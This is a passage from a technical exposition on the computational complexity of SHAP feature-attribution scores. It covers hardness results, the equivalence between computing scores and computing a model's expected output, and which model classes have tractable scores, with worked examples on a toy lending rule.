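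They also found why reductions to Shapley values have to calculate with the oracle's answer. The Shapley–Shubik index multiplied by $n!$ is a count of orders. With four or more players, this count is a sum of terms $k!\,(n-k-1)!$, all of them even. With three or fewer players, it is at most 6. No game gives the count 7, so no reduction can make the count equal to the number of solutions of an arbitrary problem. Deng and Papadimitriou's construction has to divide by $k!\,(m-k)!$ for this reason.

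Edith Elkind asked how hard it is to tell whether two players in a weighted voting game would gain power by merging. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra showed that the problem is in PP and conjectured that it is PP-complete. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013) proves the conjecture.

All of this hardness depends on large weights. If the weights are small, one can compute the index from a table that counts the coalitions of each size and total weight. With 100 players whose weights are at most 1,000, the table has about ten million entries, which a laptop can handle easily. But the table's size grows with the weights themselves rather than with their number of digits, so the method is not polynomial in the length of the input.

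### Thresholds that make the question easier

Some thresholds are easier to test than others. In a voting game, a player can never harm a coalition by joining it, so every term in the player's Shapley value is zero or positive. The value is therefore positive exactly when some coalition wins with the player and loses without them. Such a coalition is a short proof that the value is positive, so testing whether the value exceeds zero is in NP, not just PP. However, *Shapley Meets Shapley* (2013) cites this problem as NP-complete.

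*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the blame for a fault among the states of a system. It separates three problems: deciding whether a state's share is positive, deciding whether it exceeds $t$, and computing it. For one version of the measure, when the goal is to reach a target state, deciding positivity is NP-complete and computing the share, as a counting problem, is #P-complete. The paper shows that the threshold problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The counting argument for D-SHAP would improve this upper bound to PP, since checking whether a state is decisive in a given order takes polynomial time.

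Thresholds other than zero can also be special. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) deals with creditors whose claims exceed the estate. In a restricted family of these games, one creditor claims 1, all the other claims are even, and the estate is half the total claims, rounded down. The small creditor's value is then at most 1/2, because the creditor's contributions in any order and in its reverse add up to at most 1. The value is below 1/2 exactly when some such pair adds up to less than 1, so one order from that pair is enough to prove that the value is below 1/2. Deciding whether the value is below 1/2 is NP-complete.

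Marzouk and colleagues use special thresholds in several hardness proofs. For classifiers that take a vote among decision trees, they turn a formula into a model with one extra feature, whose baseline score is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For a type of recurrent neural network, they simulate a voting game so that a feature's score is positive exactly when the corresponding player has some influence. Networks built from $\sigma$ can only simulate the game approximately, so for these they compare the score with a small positive number instead of 0. Hardness for one particular threshold makes D-SHAP hard because $t$ is part of its input.

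For models in general, a positive score has no such short proof, because contributions can be negative and cancel. One example is a model with three fair features that returns 1 only on $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. When the input being explained is $(1,1,1)$, learning $X_1$ raises the expected output by 1/4 if only $X_2$ is known, lowers it by 1/4 if only $X_3$ is known, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The contributions cancel, so the score of $X_1$ is 0, even though changing $X_1$ can change the output.

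## Why computing the scores is as hard as computing a model's average output

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, if the features are independent, a polynomial-time algorithm for a model's average output yields one for all its SHAP scores, and the reverse also holds. Computing the scores is therefore not much harder than computing the average, even though each score involves the model's expected output for every subset of the features.

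The expectation problem is to compute $\mathbf{E}[F]$, the average output of a model $F$ under a given distribution with independent features. For every model $F$, this problem and F-SHAP, the problem of computing the model's SHAP scores, reduce to each other by Cook reductions. Neither reduction alters the model, so this theorem extends to any class of models. For 0/1 classifiers, D-SHAP, the problem of testing a score against a threshold, is equally hard, because binary search can recover the scores from the answers to such tests.

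### From the scores to the average

This direction takes one line. By the efficiency identity,

$$\mathbf{E}[F] = F(x)-\sum_i \mathrm{SHAP}(i),$$

so one call to an oracle for F-SHAP and one run of the model give the average.

With fair, independent features, the identity also turns scores into counts, as it did for the lending rule. Arenas and colleagues state this as a lemma about $\#\mathrm{SAT}(M)$, the number of inputs that a 0/1 classifier $M$ with $n$ binary features accepts. For every input $e$ that one might explain,

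$$\#\mathrm{SAT}(M)=2^n\Big(M(e)-\sum_i\mathrm{SHAP}(i)\Big).$$

Any choice of $e$ gives the same count. In the lending rule $X_0$ AND ($X_1$ OR $X_2$), the scores for the rejected applicant $(0,0,0)$ add up to $-3/8$, so the count is $8\,(0+3/8) = 3$, the same as for the approved applicant $(1,1,1)$. The only other condition is that $M$ runs in polynomial time.

The lemma covers fewer models than the equivalence theorem and gives a reduction in only one direction, from counting to scoring, but it requires scores only for the uniform distribution. So if counting is #P-hard for a class of classifiers, scoring is #P-hard for that class even under the uniform distribution, whereas the equivalence theorem is about all distributions with independent features taken together.

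### Grouping the subsets by size

The other direction is to compute a score from averages. Let $X_0$ be the feature to score, let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the others, and let $p_j$ be the probability that $X_j=1$. The model now has $n+1$ features. For the moment they are all binary, and the input to explain is $(1,\dots,1)$.

The weight of a subset depends only on its size, so the subsets of each size can share a term:

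$$\mathrm{SHAP}(X_0)=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{D_k}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad D_k=\sum_{|S|=k}\Big(v(S\cup\{X_0\})-v(S)\Big),$$

where $S$ ranges over subsets of the other $n$ features and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of those subsets that have size $k$. Only the $n+1$ numbers $D_0,\dots,D_n$ are now missing.

Next, split the model in two. Let $F_1$ be the function that remains when $X_0$ is fixed at 1, and $F_0$ the one that remains when it is fixed at 0. In the lending rule, with income as $X_0$, $F_1$ is "$X_1$ OR $X_2$" and $F_0$ is always 0, since nobody gets a loan without an income. If $X_0$ is known, the expected output of $F$ is that of $F_1$. If $X_0$ is unknown, it equals 1 with probability $p_0$, so

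$$v(S)=p_0\,\mathbf{E}[F_1\mid X_S=1]+(1-p_0)\,\mathbf{E}[F_0\mid X_S=1].$$

Subtracting this from $\mathbf{E}[F_1\mid X_S=1]$ and adding up over all sets of size $k$ gives

$$D_k=(1-p_0)\big(v_k(F_1)-v_k(F_0)\big),\qquad v_k(G)=\sum_{|S|=k}\mathbf{E}[G\mid X_S=1].$$

The hard part is computing the sums $v_k(G)$. The first and last are easy, because $v_0(G)$ is the average of $G$ and $v_n(G)$ is its value at $(1,\dots,1)$. But with 29 other features, $v_{14}(G)$ is a sum of 77,558,760 conditional expectations.

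### Shifting the probabilities

Van den Broeck and colleagues get at these sums by changing the distribution. For a number $z\ge 0$, they replace every probability $p_j$ with

$$p_j'=\frac{p_j+z}{1+z}$$

and write $\mathbf{E}_z[G]$ for the average of $G$ under the new probabilities. The key identity is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}z^k\,v_k(G)=(1+z)^n\,\mathbf{E}_z[G].$$

They prove it by writing each conditional expectation as a sum over inputs and exchanging the order of summation. A coin toss shows more directly why it holds. The new probability is a mixture:

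$$p_j'=\frac{z}{1+z}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{1+z}\cdot p_j.$$

One can therefore draw $X_j$ from the new distribution by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability $z/(1+z)$, then setting $X_j$ to 1 on heads or drawing it from its original distribution on tails.

Let $S$ be the set of features whose coins landed heads. Each set $S$ has probability $z^{|S|}/(1+z)^n$. Given $S$, the features in it equal 1 and the rest follow their original distribution, so the average of $G$ is $\mathbf{E}[G\mid X_S=1]$. Weighting these averages by their probabilities, summing over all $S$, and multiplying by $(1+z)^n$ gives the identity.

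In other words, one average under shifted probabilities already contains all $2^n$ conditional expectations, and $z$ controls how much weight the larger sets receive.

The algebraic proof would divide by zero if the explained value of some feature had probability 0. The coin argument still works in that case, as long as "conditioning" on a feature means fixing it at that value. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same reading for independent continuous features, for which any exact value has probability 0.

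### Recovering the sums from n+1 averages

The left side of the identity is a polynomial in $z$ of degree at most $n$ whose coefficients are the unknown sums. An oracle for the expectation problem gives the polynomial's value at any chosen $z$. Its values at $n+1$ different choices of $z$ give a system of linear equations for the coefficients. The matrix of this system has a row $1, z, z^2, \dots, z^n$ for each choice of $z$. This is a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible when the choices of $z$ are all different, so the system determines the coefficients.

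For the income feature in the lending rule, $n=2$, so three values of $z$ are enough. The simplest choice is 0, 1 and 2, where $z=0$ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| $z$ | Shifted probability of $X_1=1$ and of $X_2=1$ | $\mathbf{E}_z[X_1 \text{ OR } X_2]$ | Multiplied by $(1+z)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 15/4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 35/36 | 35/4 |

The equations are $v_0=3/4$, $v_0+v_1+v_2=15/4$ and $v_0+2v_1+4v_2=35/4$. Their solution is $v_0=3/4$, $v_1=2$ and $v_2=1$, so the polynomial is $3/4+2z+z^2$. We can check $v_1$ directly, since knowing that either feature is 1 makes "$X_1$ OR $X_2$" certain to hold, so each of the two features contributes 1.

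All the sums for $F_0$ are 0. Multiplying by $1-p_0=1/2$ gives $D_0=3/8$, $D_1=1$ and $D_2=1/2$. The weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(X_0)=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac38+\tfrac16\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{11}{24},$$

which agrees with the calculation from the six orders.

For the guarantor feature, $X_1$, the rule becomes $X_0$ with a guarantor and $X_0$ AND $X_2$ without one. The respective polynomials are $\tfrac12+\tfrac32z+z^2$ and $\tfrac14+z+z^2$, and their difference is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12z$. Halving the coefficients and applying the weights gives $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, as before.

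We can get the averages of both $F_0$ and $F_1$ by querying the oracle only about $F$. Setting the probability of $X_0=1$ to 1 gives the average of $F_1$, and setting it to 0 gives the average of $F_0$. This matters for classes of models that contain $F$ but might not contain $F_0$ and $F_1$.

### The cost of the reduction

Scoring one feature takes $n+1$ values of $z$ and two oracle calls for each. A model with 30 features needs 60 calls per feature, or 1,800 for all the scores, while the direct method goes through about a billion subsets. The probabilities also stay short. If $p=a/b$, the shifted probability is $(a+zb)/(b(1+z))$, which is only a few digits longer when $z$ is a small whole number. Van den Broeck and colleagues count another $O(n^3)$ steps for solving the linear system.

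Some of the calls are redundant. The subsets that lack $X_0$ are all the subsets minus those that contain it, so one can interpolate once for the whole model $F$ and then only for the $F_1$ of each feature. That reduces the 1,800 calls to 931.

For certain logical circuits, an algorithm by Arenas and colleagues computes the same sums $v_k$ in one pass through the circuit, without the oracle.

The theorem simplifies proofs because an average is easier to analyse than a score. Standke and colleagues use it to study how much each column's weight contributes to the ranking of the rows in a table. One of their measures counts the pairs of rows whose order changes when the weights change. The expected count is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability that the pair swaps places. If the ranking is lexicographic, meaning that later columns only break ties, each probability is easy to compute, so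 the theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the scores. In their example, a table with four rows and two columns, the four equally likely choices of weights change the order of 0, 3, 3 and 0 pairs. The average is 3/2, and the two weights score 3/4 each.

### An integral in place of the linear system

The linear system can be solved accurately with exact fractions, but rounding causes problems. With 30 features and $z=0,1,\dots,29$, the largest entry of the matrix is $29^{29}$, about $10^{42}$, while ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 digits. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes the system's sensitivity to errors as exponential and proposes replacing the system with an integral.

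The integral comes from Guillermo Owen's work on cooperative games. Let every other player join a coalition independently with probability $t$. As *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, a player's Shapley value is that player's expected contribution, averaged over all $t$ from 0 to 1. For SHAP, "joining" means becoming known, which is the same as heads in the coin toss, so $t=z/(1+z)$. Each other feature then equals 1 with probability $p_j+t(1-p_j)$, and

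$$\mathrm{SHAP}(X_0)=(1-p_0)\int_0^1\big(\mathbf{E}_t[F_1]-\mathbf{E}_t[F_0]\big)\,dt,$$

where $\mathbf{E}_t$ is the average under these probabilities.

For income in the lending rule, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each equal 0 with probability $(1-t)/2$, so the score is

$$\frac12\int_0^1\Big(1-\frac{(1-t)^2}{4}\Big)dt=\frac12\cdot\frac{11}{12}=\frac{11}{24}.$$

The integrand is a polynomial in $t$, so a weighted sum of its values at a few points gives the integral exactly. Simpson's rule is enough here. The values at $t=0$, $1/2$ and $1$ are 3/4, 15/16 and 1, so the integral is $(3/4+4\cdot15/16+1)/6=11/12$.

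*QuadraSHAP* uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses its points to integrate polynomials of the highest possible degree. It needs half as many points as interpolation (15 rather than 30 for a model with 30 features), and all its weights are positive, which keeps rounding errors from growing. But most of the points are irrational, so the method suits floating-point software better than a reduction between exact problems. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) still uses interpolation, applying it to a simplified stand-in for the original game. It recovers the stand-in's exact Shapley values from $n$ evaluations per player, where $n$ is the number of players.

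### Features with more than two values

Suppose collateral can be a house, a car or nothing, and the applicant has a house. The value function only fixes collateral at "house", the explained value, so the scores depend only on the distinction between that value and any other. Van den Broeck and colleagues therefore project the model onto binary features. The projected model $F_\pi$ takes as input, for each feature, only whether it has the explained value, and returns the average of $F$ over the inputs that match. They prove that $F_\pi$ and $F$ have the same scores.

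An oracle for the average of $F$ can also find the average of $F_\pi$, even if $F_\pi$ is a complicated function outside the class of models. If the calculation requires feature $i$ to have its explained value with probability $q_i$, we change the input distribution of $F$ so that this value has probability $q_i$ and the other values share the remaining $1-q_i$ in their original proportions. The average of $F$ under this new distribution equals the average of $F_\pi$.

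The shift by $z$ adds $z$ to the probability of the explained value, then divides all the feature's probabilities by $1+z$. If house, car and nothing have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and house is the explained value, then $z=1$ changes them to 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

The published proof has a small error at this point. Its normalising constant is a product over all the features, so the new probabilities of a single feature generally don't add up to 1. Normalising each feature separately, as above, repairs the proof.

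### Why the oracle must accept changed probabilities

Even if we need the scores only for fair features, the reduction uses averages at probabilities such as 3/4 and 5/6. A program that only counts satisfying assignments cannot compute these averages directly.

In *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023), Kara, Olteanu and Suciu faced this difficulty with a simpler score, the Shapley value of a variable in a logical function with no data distribution. An earlier paper, *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering* (2021), had reduced a database version of the problem to computing the probability that a query holds when each fact is present at random. It left open whether a reduction exists in the opposite direction. Kara and colleagues instead proved that computing the score is equivalent to plain counting, by changing the formula rather than the probabilities. They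 replace each variable with an OR of $\ell$ new variables and count the satisfying assignments for several values of $\ell$. The counts again form a Vandermonde system.

The same technique works for SHAP scores with fair features. An OR of $\ell$ fair variables equals 1 with probability $1-2^{-\ell}$, which is the shifted probability for $z=2^{\ell-1}-1$. For example, replacing each variable of "$X_1$ OR $X_2$" with an OR of two new ones gives an OR of four variables, which is true for 15 of the 16 assignments. This matches the entry of 15/16 for $z=1$ in the table above. The technique only helps if the class of models contains the enlarged formulas or the program can convert them into models in the class.

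Without changes to either the probabilities or the formula, counting may reveal nothing about the scores. Take any formula $\psi$ and a new variable $Y$, and let the model return 1 when $Y$ and $\psi$ have the same truth value. Whatever $\psi$ is, exactly half of all inputs satisfy this model, so counting them takes no work. With fair features, however, the integral formula gives

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(Y)=\int_0^1\mathbf{E}_t[\psi]\,dt-\frac12,$$

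where each variable of $\psi$ equals 1 with probability $(1+t)/2$.

These scores are #P-hard to compute. To count the satisfying assignments of a formula $\varphi$ with $n$ variables, let $\psi$ be the formula that is true exactly when $\varphi$ holds and $m$ extra variables are all 0. The integrand is then $\mathbf{E}_t[\varphi]\,((1-t)/2)^m$. The scores for $m=0,1,\dots,n$ determine the polynomial $\mathbf{E}_t[\varphi]$, and its value at $t=0$ is the fraction of assignments that satisfy $\varphi$. Under the usual assumption about counting, computing the scores for a class can therefore be hard even when counting is easy and the distribution is uniform, so the converse of Arenas and colleagues' lemma fails.

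This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, because the expectation problem for this class is #P-hard as well. An oracle for that problem must also accept the distribution in which $Y$ is always 1, and under that distribution the model's average is the average of $\psi$.

*Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (2024) gives a later result of the same form as the theorem. It shows that computing a family of scores, including expected Shapley and Banzhaf values, reduces to computing expected values, again with probabilities as part of the input.

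### Where the proof needs independence

The efficiency identity holds for every distribution, so computing the scores is at least as hard as computing the average even when the features are dependent. The opposite reduction uses independence twice. Splitting $F$ into $F_0$ and $F_1$ requires that $X_0$ still equals 1 with probability $p_0$ after some of the other features are fixed. The coin toss requires that fixing the features in $S$ does not affect the distribution of the rest.

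The earlier example, in which $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ and the model returns $X_1$, violates both assumptions. Fixing $X_2$ at 0 or at 1 gives the same function, so $F_0=F_1$ and the reduction gives $X_2$ a score of 0 instead of the correct conditional score, 1/4.

No polynomial-time reduction from computing SHAP scores to computing the average output can work for every distribution, unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. When the distribution is given by a data set, one pass through the rows gives the average output of any model that runs in polynomial time, yet F-SHAP is #P-hard on such distributions.

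## Which models have tractable scores when features are independent

Van den Broeck and colleagues used the equivalence between computing SHAP scores and computing a model's average output to determine which common models have tractable scores. The scores are tractable for linear regression, decision trees and some logical circuits, but hard to compute for logistic regression, sigmoid neural networks and general logical formulas. A small change to a model can affect tractability. For a forest of decision trees, the scores are easy to compute if the forest averages the trees' outputs, but #P-hard if it takes their majority vote.

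### Models that are easy to average

A linear regression model outputs $w_0+\sum_i w_iX_i$. Its average output is simply its output on the average input.

Generalized additive models replace each product $w_iX_i$ with a function $f_i(X_i)$. Expectation is still linear, so the score of feature $i$ is $f_i(x_i)-\mathbf{E}[f_i(X_i)]$. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that this is easy to compute for any type of function if each feature has a short list of possible values. If a feature is a number with many digits and its function is a neural network, the list is too long to go through, and computing the scores is #P-hard.

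Factorization machines add a term $w_{ij}X_iX_j$ for each pair of features to a linear model. They save space by computing $w_{ij}$ from two short vectors, one for each feature. When features are independent, the average of $X_iX_j$ is the product of the two features' averages, so the model's average output is a sum of only about $n^2/2$ simple terms.

A decision tree tests one feature at each branching point, and every input reaches exactly one leaf. The average output is therefore the sum, over all leaves, of the leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. With independent features, this probability is a product with one factor for each feature on the path. A tree for the lending rule $X_0$ AND ($X_1$ OR $X_2$) can test income first, then the guarantor, and then the collateral if there is no guarantor. Two leaves have value 1, meaning approval, and an applicant reaches them with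 probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, so the average output is 3/8.

If a model sums or averages the outputs of many trees, its expected output is the sum or average of the trees' expected outputs. The work of computing it therefore grows in proportion to the number of trees.

Some logical formulas are easy because their clauses form a simple pattern. Take the chain

$$(X_1\lor X_2)\land(X_2\lor X_3)\land\dots\land(X_{n-1}\lor X_n),$$

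where $\lor$ means OR and $\land$ means AND. We can read it from left to right and remember only two numbers: how many assignments satisfy the clauses so far and end in 1, and how many end in 0. They start at 1 and 1. Each new variable turns $(a,b)$ into $(a+b,\,a)$, because a 0 may only follow a 1. This gives (2, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 3), so with four variables 8 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula. The same method works with unequal probabilities.

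We can draw a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF, an AND of ORs) as a graph that joins two variables whenever they share a clause. The treewidth of this graph measures how far it is from being a tree. A similar algorithm tracks the values of several variables at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the treewidth but not with the length of the formula. Computing SHAP scores therefore takes polynomial time for CNF formulas whose treewidth stays below a fixed bound.

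The most recent model shown to have tractable scores is the tensor train, which originated in quantum physics. It assigns a matrix to every possible value of every feature, and its output is the product of the matrices that match the input. Independence again makes the average of the product equal to the product of the averages, so we can average each feature's matrices and multiply the results. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, show that decision trees, summed tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks all translate into tensor trains. They also prove that parallel processors can compute the scores in polylogarithmic time, where the number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Part of the speed comes from multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs at the same time, which reduces a chain of 1,024 matrices to one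 in ten rounds.

These results depend little on the particular weights in the Shapley formula. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, prove the equivalence with average outputs for every score that weights subsets only by their size and gives the empty set a positive weight. Both lists therefore also hold for the Banzhaf value, which gives all subsets equal weight. Computing it takes only two averages per feature, compared with $2n$ for a SHAP score.

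### Deterministic and decomposable circuits

The broadest class of logical models that Van den Broeck and colleagues list as tractable is deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with the features at the bottom and a single output at the top. An AND gate is decomposable if its inputs depend on separate sets of features. An OR gate is deterministic if no assignment of values to the features makes two of its inputs true at once. If every AND and OR gate satisfies its condition, the probability that each gate outputs true is easy to work out from the bottom up. It is the product of the inputs' probabilities at an AND gate, their sum at an OR gate, and 1 minus the input's probability at a NOT gate.

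Decision trees and binary decision diagrams (which are like decision trees, but with branches that can merge) can be translated into such circuits in linear time. The circuits can be exponentially smaller than the equivalent trees. They are often called d-DNNFs, for "deterministic decomposable negation normal form", if their NOT gates apply only to single features.

The lending rule as usually written does not qualify, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ can both be 1. However, we can rewrite it as

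$$X_0 \text{ AND } \big(X_1 \text{ OR } (\text{NOT } X_1 \text{ AND } X_2)\big),$$

which meets both conditions.

The algorithm of Arenas and colleagues computes SHAP scores from such a circuit by storing one number $\alpha_g(\ell)$ for each gate $g and each set size $\ell$. This number is the sum, over all sets of $\ell$ features below the gate, of the gate's expected output when the features in the set are fixed at their values in the explained input. At the output gate, these numbers are the sums $v_k$ that the reduction in the previous section recovers by interpolation.

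The algorithm goes through the circuit from the bottom up, using these rules:

- For a feature $y$ that equals 1 with probability $p_y$, $\alpha(0)=p_y$, and $\alpha(1)$ is the value of $y$ in the explained input.
- For a constant gate, $\alpha(0)$ is the constant.
- For a NOT gate with $m$ features below it, $\alpha(\ell)=\binom{m}{\ell}-\alpha'(\ell)$, where $\alpha'$ belongs to its input. There are $\binom{m}{\ell}$ sets of size $\ell$, and for each one the expected output is 1 minus the input's.
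- For an OR gate whose inputs depend on the same features, $\alpha(\ell)=\alpha_1(\ell)+\alpha_2(\ell)$. If the first input lacks $r$ of the gate's features, $\sum_j\alpha_1(j)\binom{r}{\ell-j}$ takes the place of $\alpha_1(\ell)$, because knowing any of those $r$ features makes no difference to that input. The same goes for the second input.
- For an AND gate, $\alpha(\ell)=\sum_j\alpha_1(j)\,\alpha_2(\ell-j)$. Every set of known features splits in exactly one way into a part below each input, and the two inputs are independent.

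These rules assume that AND and OR gates have two inputs. A chain of two-input gates can replace a gate with more inputs.

To find income's score in the lending rule, we first set $X_0$ to 1, which leaves only the part in brackets. The next table shows the stored numbers when the explained input is $(1,1,1)$ and the features are fair.

| Gate | $\alpha(0)$ | $\alpha(1)$ | $\alpha(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
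| $X_1$ | 1/2 | 1 | |
| $X_2$ | 1/2 | 1 | |
| NOT $X_1$ | 1/2 | 0 | |
| NOT $X_1$ AND $X_2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $X_1$, adjusted for the missing $X_2$ | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| OR gate | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |

The last row matches the sums that three values of $z$ gave before. In a second pass, we set $X_0$ to 0, which makes everything at the output gate 0. If $\gamma(k)$ and $\delta(k)$ are the output gate's numbers from the two passes, the score of feature $x$ is

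$$(e_x-p_x)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\big(\gamma(k)-\delta(k)\big),$$

where $e_x$ is its value in the explained input. For income this is $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac16\cdot2+\tfrac13\cdot1\right)=\tfrac{11}{24}$.

Arenas and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a rule for accepting conference papers. A paper must follow the guidelines, and it must contain either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. They explain why the rule accepts a paper that has everything except the deep result. When each feature is independently true with probability 1/2, following the guidelines scores 23/64, the framework and the applications score 15/64 each, and the absence of a deep result scores $-9/64$. The scores add up to 11/16, the difference between the rule's output for this paper, 1, and its average output, 5/16.

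Computing each score takes on the order of $|C|\,n^2$ arithmetic operations, where $|C|$ is the number of wires in the circuit and $n$ is the number of features. For 1,000 wires and 30 features, that is about a million operations.

### More values and more classes

Arenas and colleagues extend the algorithm to features with more than two values by labelling the bottom gates with statements such as "collateral = car". For such a gate, $\alpha(0)$ is the probability that the statement is true, and $\alpha(1)$ is 1 if it is true of the explained input and 0 otherwise. The other rules stay the same. To score the collateral feature itself, the algorithm makes one pass for each of its possible values and weights each result by the probability of that value.

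The circuits return only 0 or 1, but Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores* (2024), extend the method to classifiers that choose among several numbered classes. Such a classifier is a weighted sum of yes/no classifiers, one for each class, with the class numbers as weights. Because SHAP scores are linear in the model, its scores are the same weighted sum of the yes/no classifiers' scores.

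One example is a tree with two binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It returns class 1 if $X_1=1$. If $X_1=0$, it returns class 0 when $X_2=0$ and class 2 when $X_2=1$. For the input $(1,1)$, the yes/no classifier for class 1 gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ scores of $1/2$ and $0$. The classifier for class 2 gives them $-3/8$ and $1/8$, which we double because the class number is 2. Adding the two sets of scores gives the tree's scores, $-1/4$ for $X_1$ and $1/4$ for $X_2$.

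These totals depend on how the classes are numbered. Renaming class 2 as class 5 would change the score of $X_1$ from $-1/4$ to $-11/8$, although the tree would still make the same distinctions. When the numbers are only labels, the separate scores for each class are more informative than their sum.

Huang and Marques-Silva also describe a version that needs only one circuit, whose constant gates can hold any number. It works for decision trees that test each feature at most once on any path. Testing a feature more than once on a path breaks decomposability, but we can restore it by merging all of that feature's tests on the path into one condition, such as "collateral is a house or a car". Each leaf then becomes an AND of conditions on different features, and no two leaves can apply to the same input.

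### Circuits without one of the conditions

The rules give wrong answers if either condition fails. With fair features, the OR rule gives $X_1$ OR $X_2$ a probability of $1/2+1/2=1$ instead of 3/4, because it double-counts the case where both features are 1. The AND rule gives $X_1$ AND $X_1$ a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

No polynomial-time algorithm can compute SHAP scores for all deterministic circuits or for all decomposable circuits, assuming that counting satisfying assignments is hard. Arenas and colleagues prove this with De Morgan's laws. "A AND B" means the same as "NOT (NOT A OR NOT B)", so we can remove all the AND gates from any circuit in linear time. The new circuit is decomposable because decomposability restricts only AND gates. We can also remove all the OR gates, which makes the circuit deterministic because determinism restricts only OR gates. An algorithm that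 needed only one of the two conditions would therefore work for every Boolean circuit, and we could use the scores to count the inputs the circuit accepts. This counting problem is #P-hard for general circuits, so computing the scores is #P-hard too, even when each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) are decomposable but usually not deterministic once we remove repetitions and contradictions within the ANDs, and their SHAP scores are #P-hard to compute. The scores of CNF formulas (ANDs of ORs) are #P-hard too. Van den Broeck and colleagues note that counting satisfying assignments remains #P-hard even when every clause has just two variables and there are no negations, although setting every variable to 1 satisfies any such formula.

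We can convert any formula into a deterministic and decomposable circuit, and for some formulas the circuit is small. According to Arenas and colleagues, Bertossi and León used this approach to compute SHAP scores for binary neural networks. In the worst case, though, the conversion takes more than polynomial time, unless we can count any formula's satisfying assignments in polynomial time.

### Why logistic regression is hard

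Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the average output of a logistic regression model is #P-hard to compute, even when all the features are fair and independent. The model differs from linear regression only in passing a weighted sum $z$ of the features through the function $\sigma$ to get a probability. If we explain $z$ itself, known as the log-odds, instead of the probability, the model is linear and the scores are easy to compute.

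The proof starts from a #P-hard counting problem. Given whole numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$ with an even total $2c$, the problem is to compute the number $P$ of ways to choose some of them so that the chosen numbers add up to $c$.

Now build a logistic regression model with one feature per number, where $X_i=1$ means that we choose $k_i$. Give feature $i$ the weight $mk_i$ and set the constant term to $-mc-m/2$, where $m$ is a number that we will fix later. If the chosen numbers add up to $s$, the weighted sum is

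$$z=m\left(s-c-\tfrac12\right).$$

A large $m$ makes the curve so steep that the output is close to 1 whenever $s$ is greater than $c$ and close to 0 otherwise.

Next, pair each choice with its opposite, in which we take exactly the numbers that we left out before. If a choice splits the total equally, so does its opposite, and both outputs are close to 0. Otherwise, one of the two has a sum above $c$ and the other a sum below it, so their outputs add up to nearly 1. Each unequal pair thus contributes about 1 to the total output and each equal pair about 0. There are $(2^n-P)/2$ unequal pairs, so

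$$\mathbf{E}[F]\approx\frac{2^n-P}{2^{n+1}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad P\approx 2^n-2^{n+1}\,\mathbf{E}[F].$$

For the numbers 1, 1 and 2, we have $n=3$ and $c=2$. With $m=10$, the weights are 10, 10 and 20, and the constant is $-25$.

| Chosen numbers | Sum $s$ | $z$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −25 | 0.0000 |
| one of the 1s (two ways) | 1 | −15 | 0.0000 |
| both 1s, or just the 2 | 2 | −5 | 0.0067 |
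| the 2 and one of the 1s (two ways) | 3 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| all three | 4 | 15 | 1.0000 |

The eight outputs average about 0.37500004, very close to 3/8. Using 3/8 gives $8-16\cdot\tfrac38=2$, which matches the number of choices that sum to 2 (both 1s, or just the 2).

We choose $m$ large enough that rounding always gives the correct count. If $m$ is at least $1.4\,(n+4)$, the outputs of each pair add up to within $1/2^{n+3}$ of 0 or 1. The errors from all $2^{n-1}$ pairs then change $2^n-2^{n+1}\mathbf{E}[F]$ by at most 1/8, so the nearest whole number is $P$. Since $m$ needs to grow only in proportion to $n$, the weights are only a few digits longer than the original numbers.

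The average also does not have to be exact. An error of up to $1/2^{n+3}$ shifts the result by at most another 1/4, which is too little to change the rounding. For 30 numbers, 33 binary digits of the average, or about ten decimal digits, are enough to count the equal splits. If we compute the average by summing the SHAP scores, each score needs about five more binary digits, because the errors of 30 scores can accumulate. The hardness therefore does not depend on the scores having infinitely many digits.

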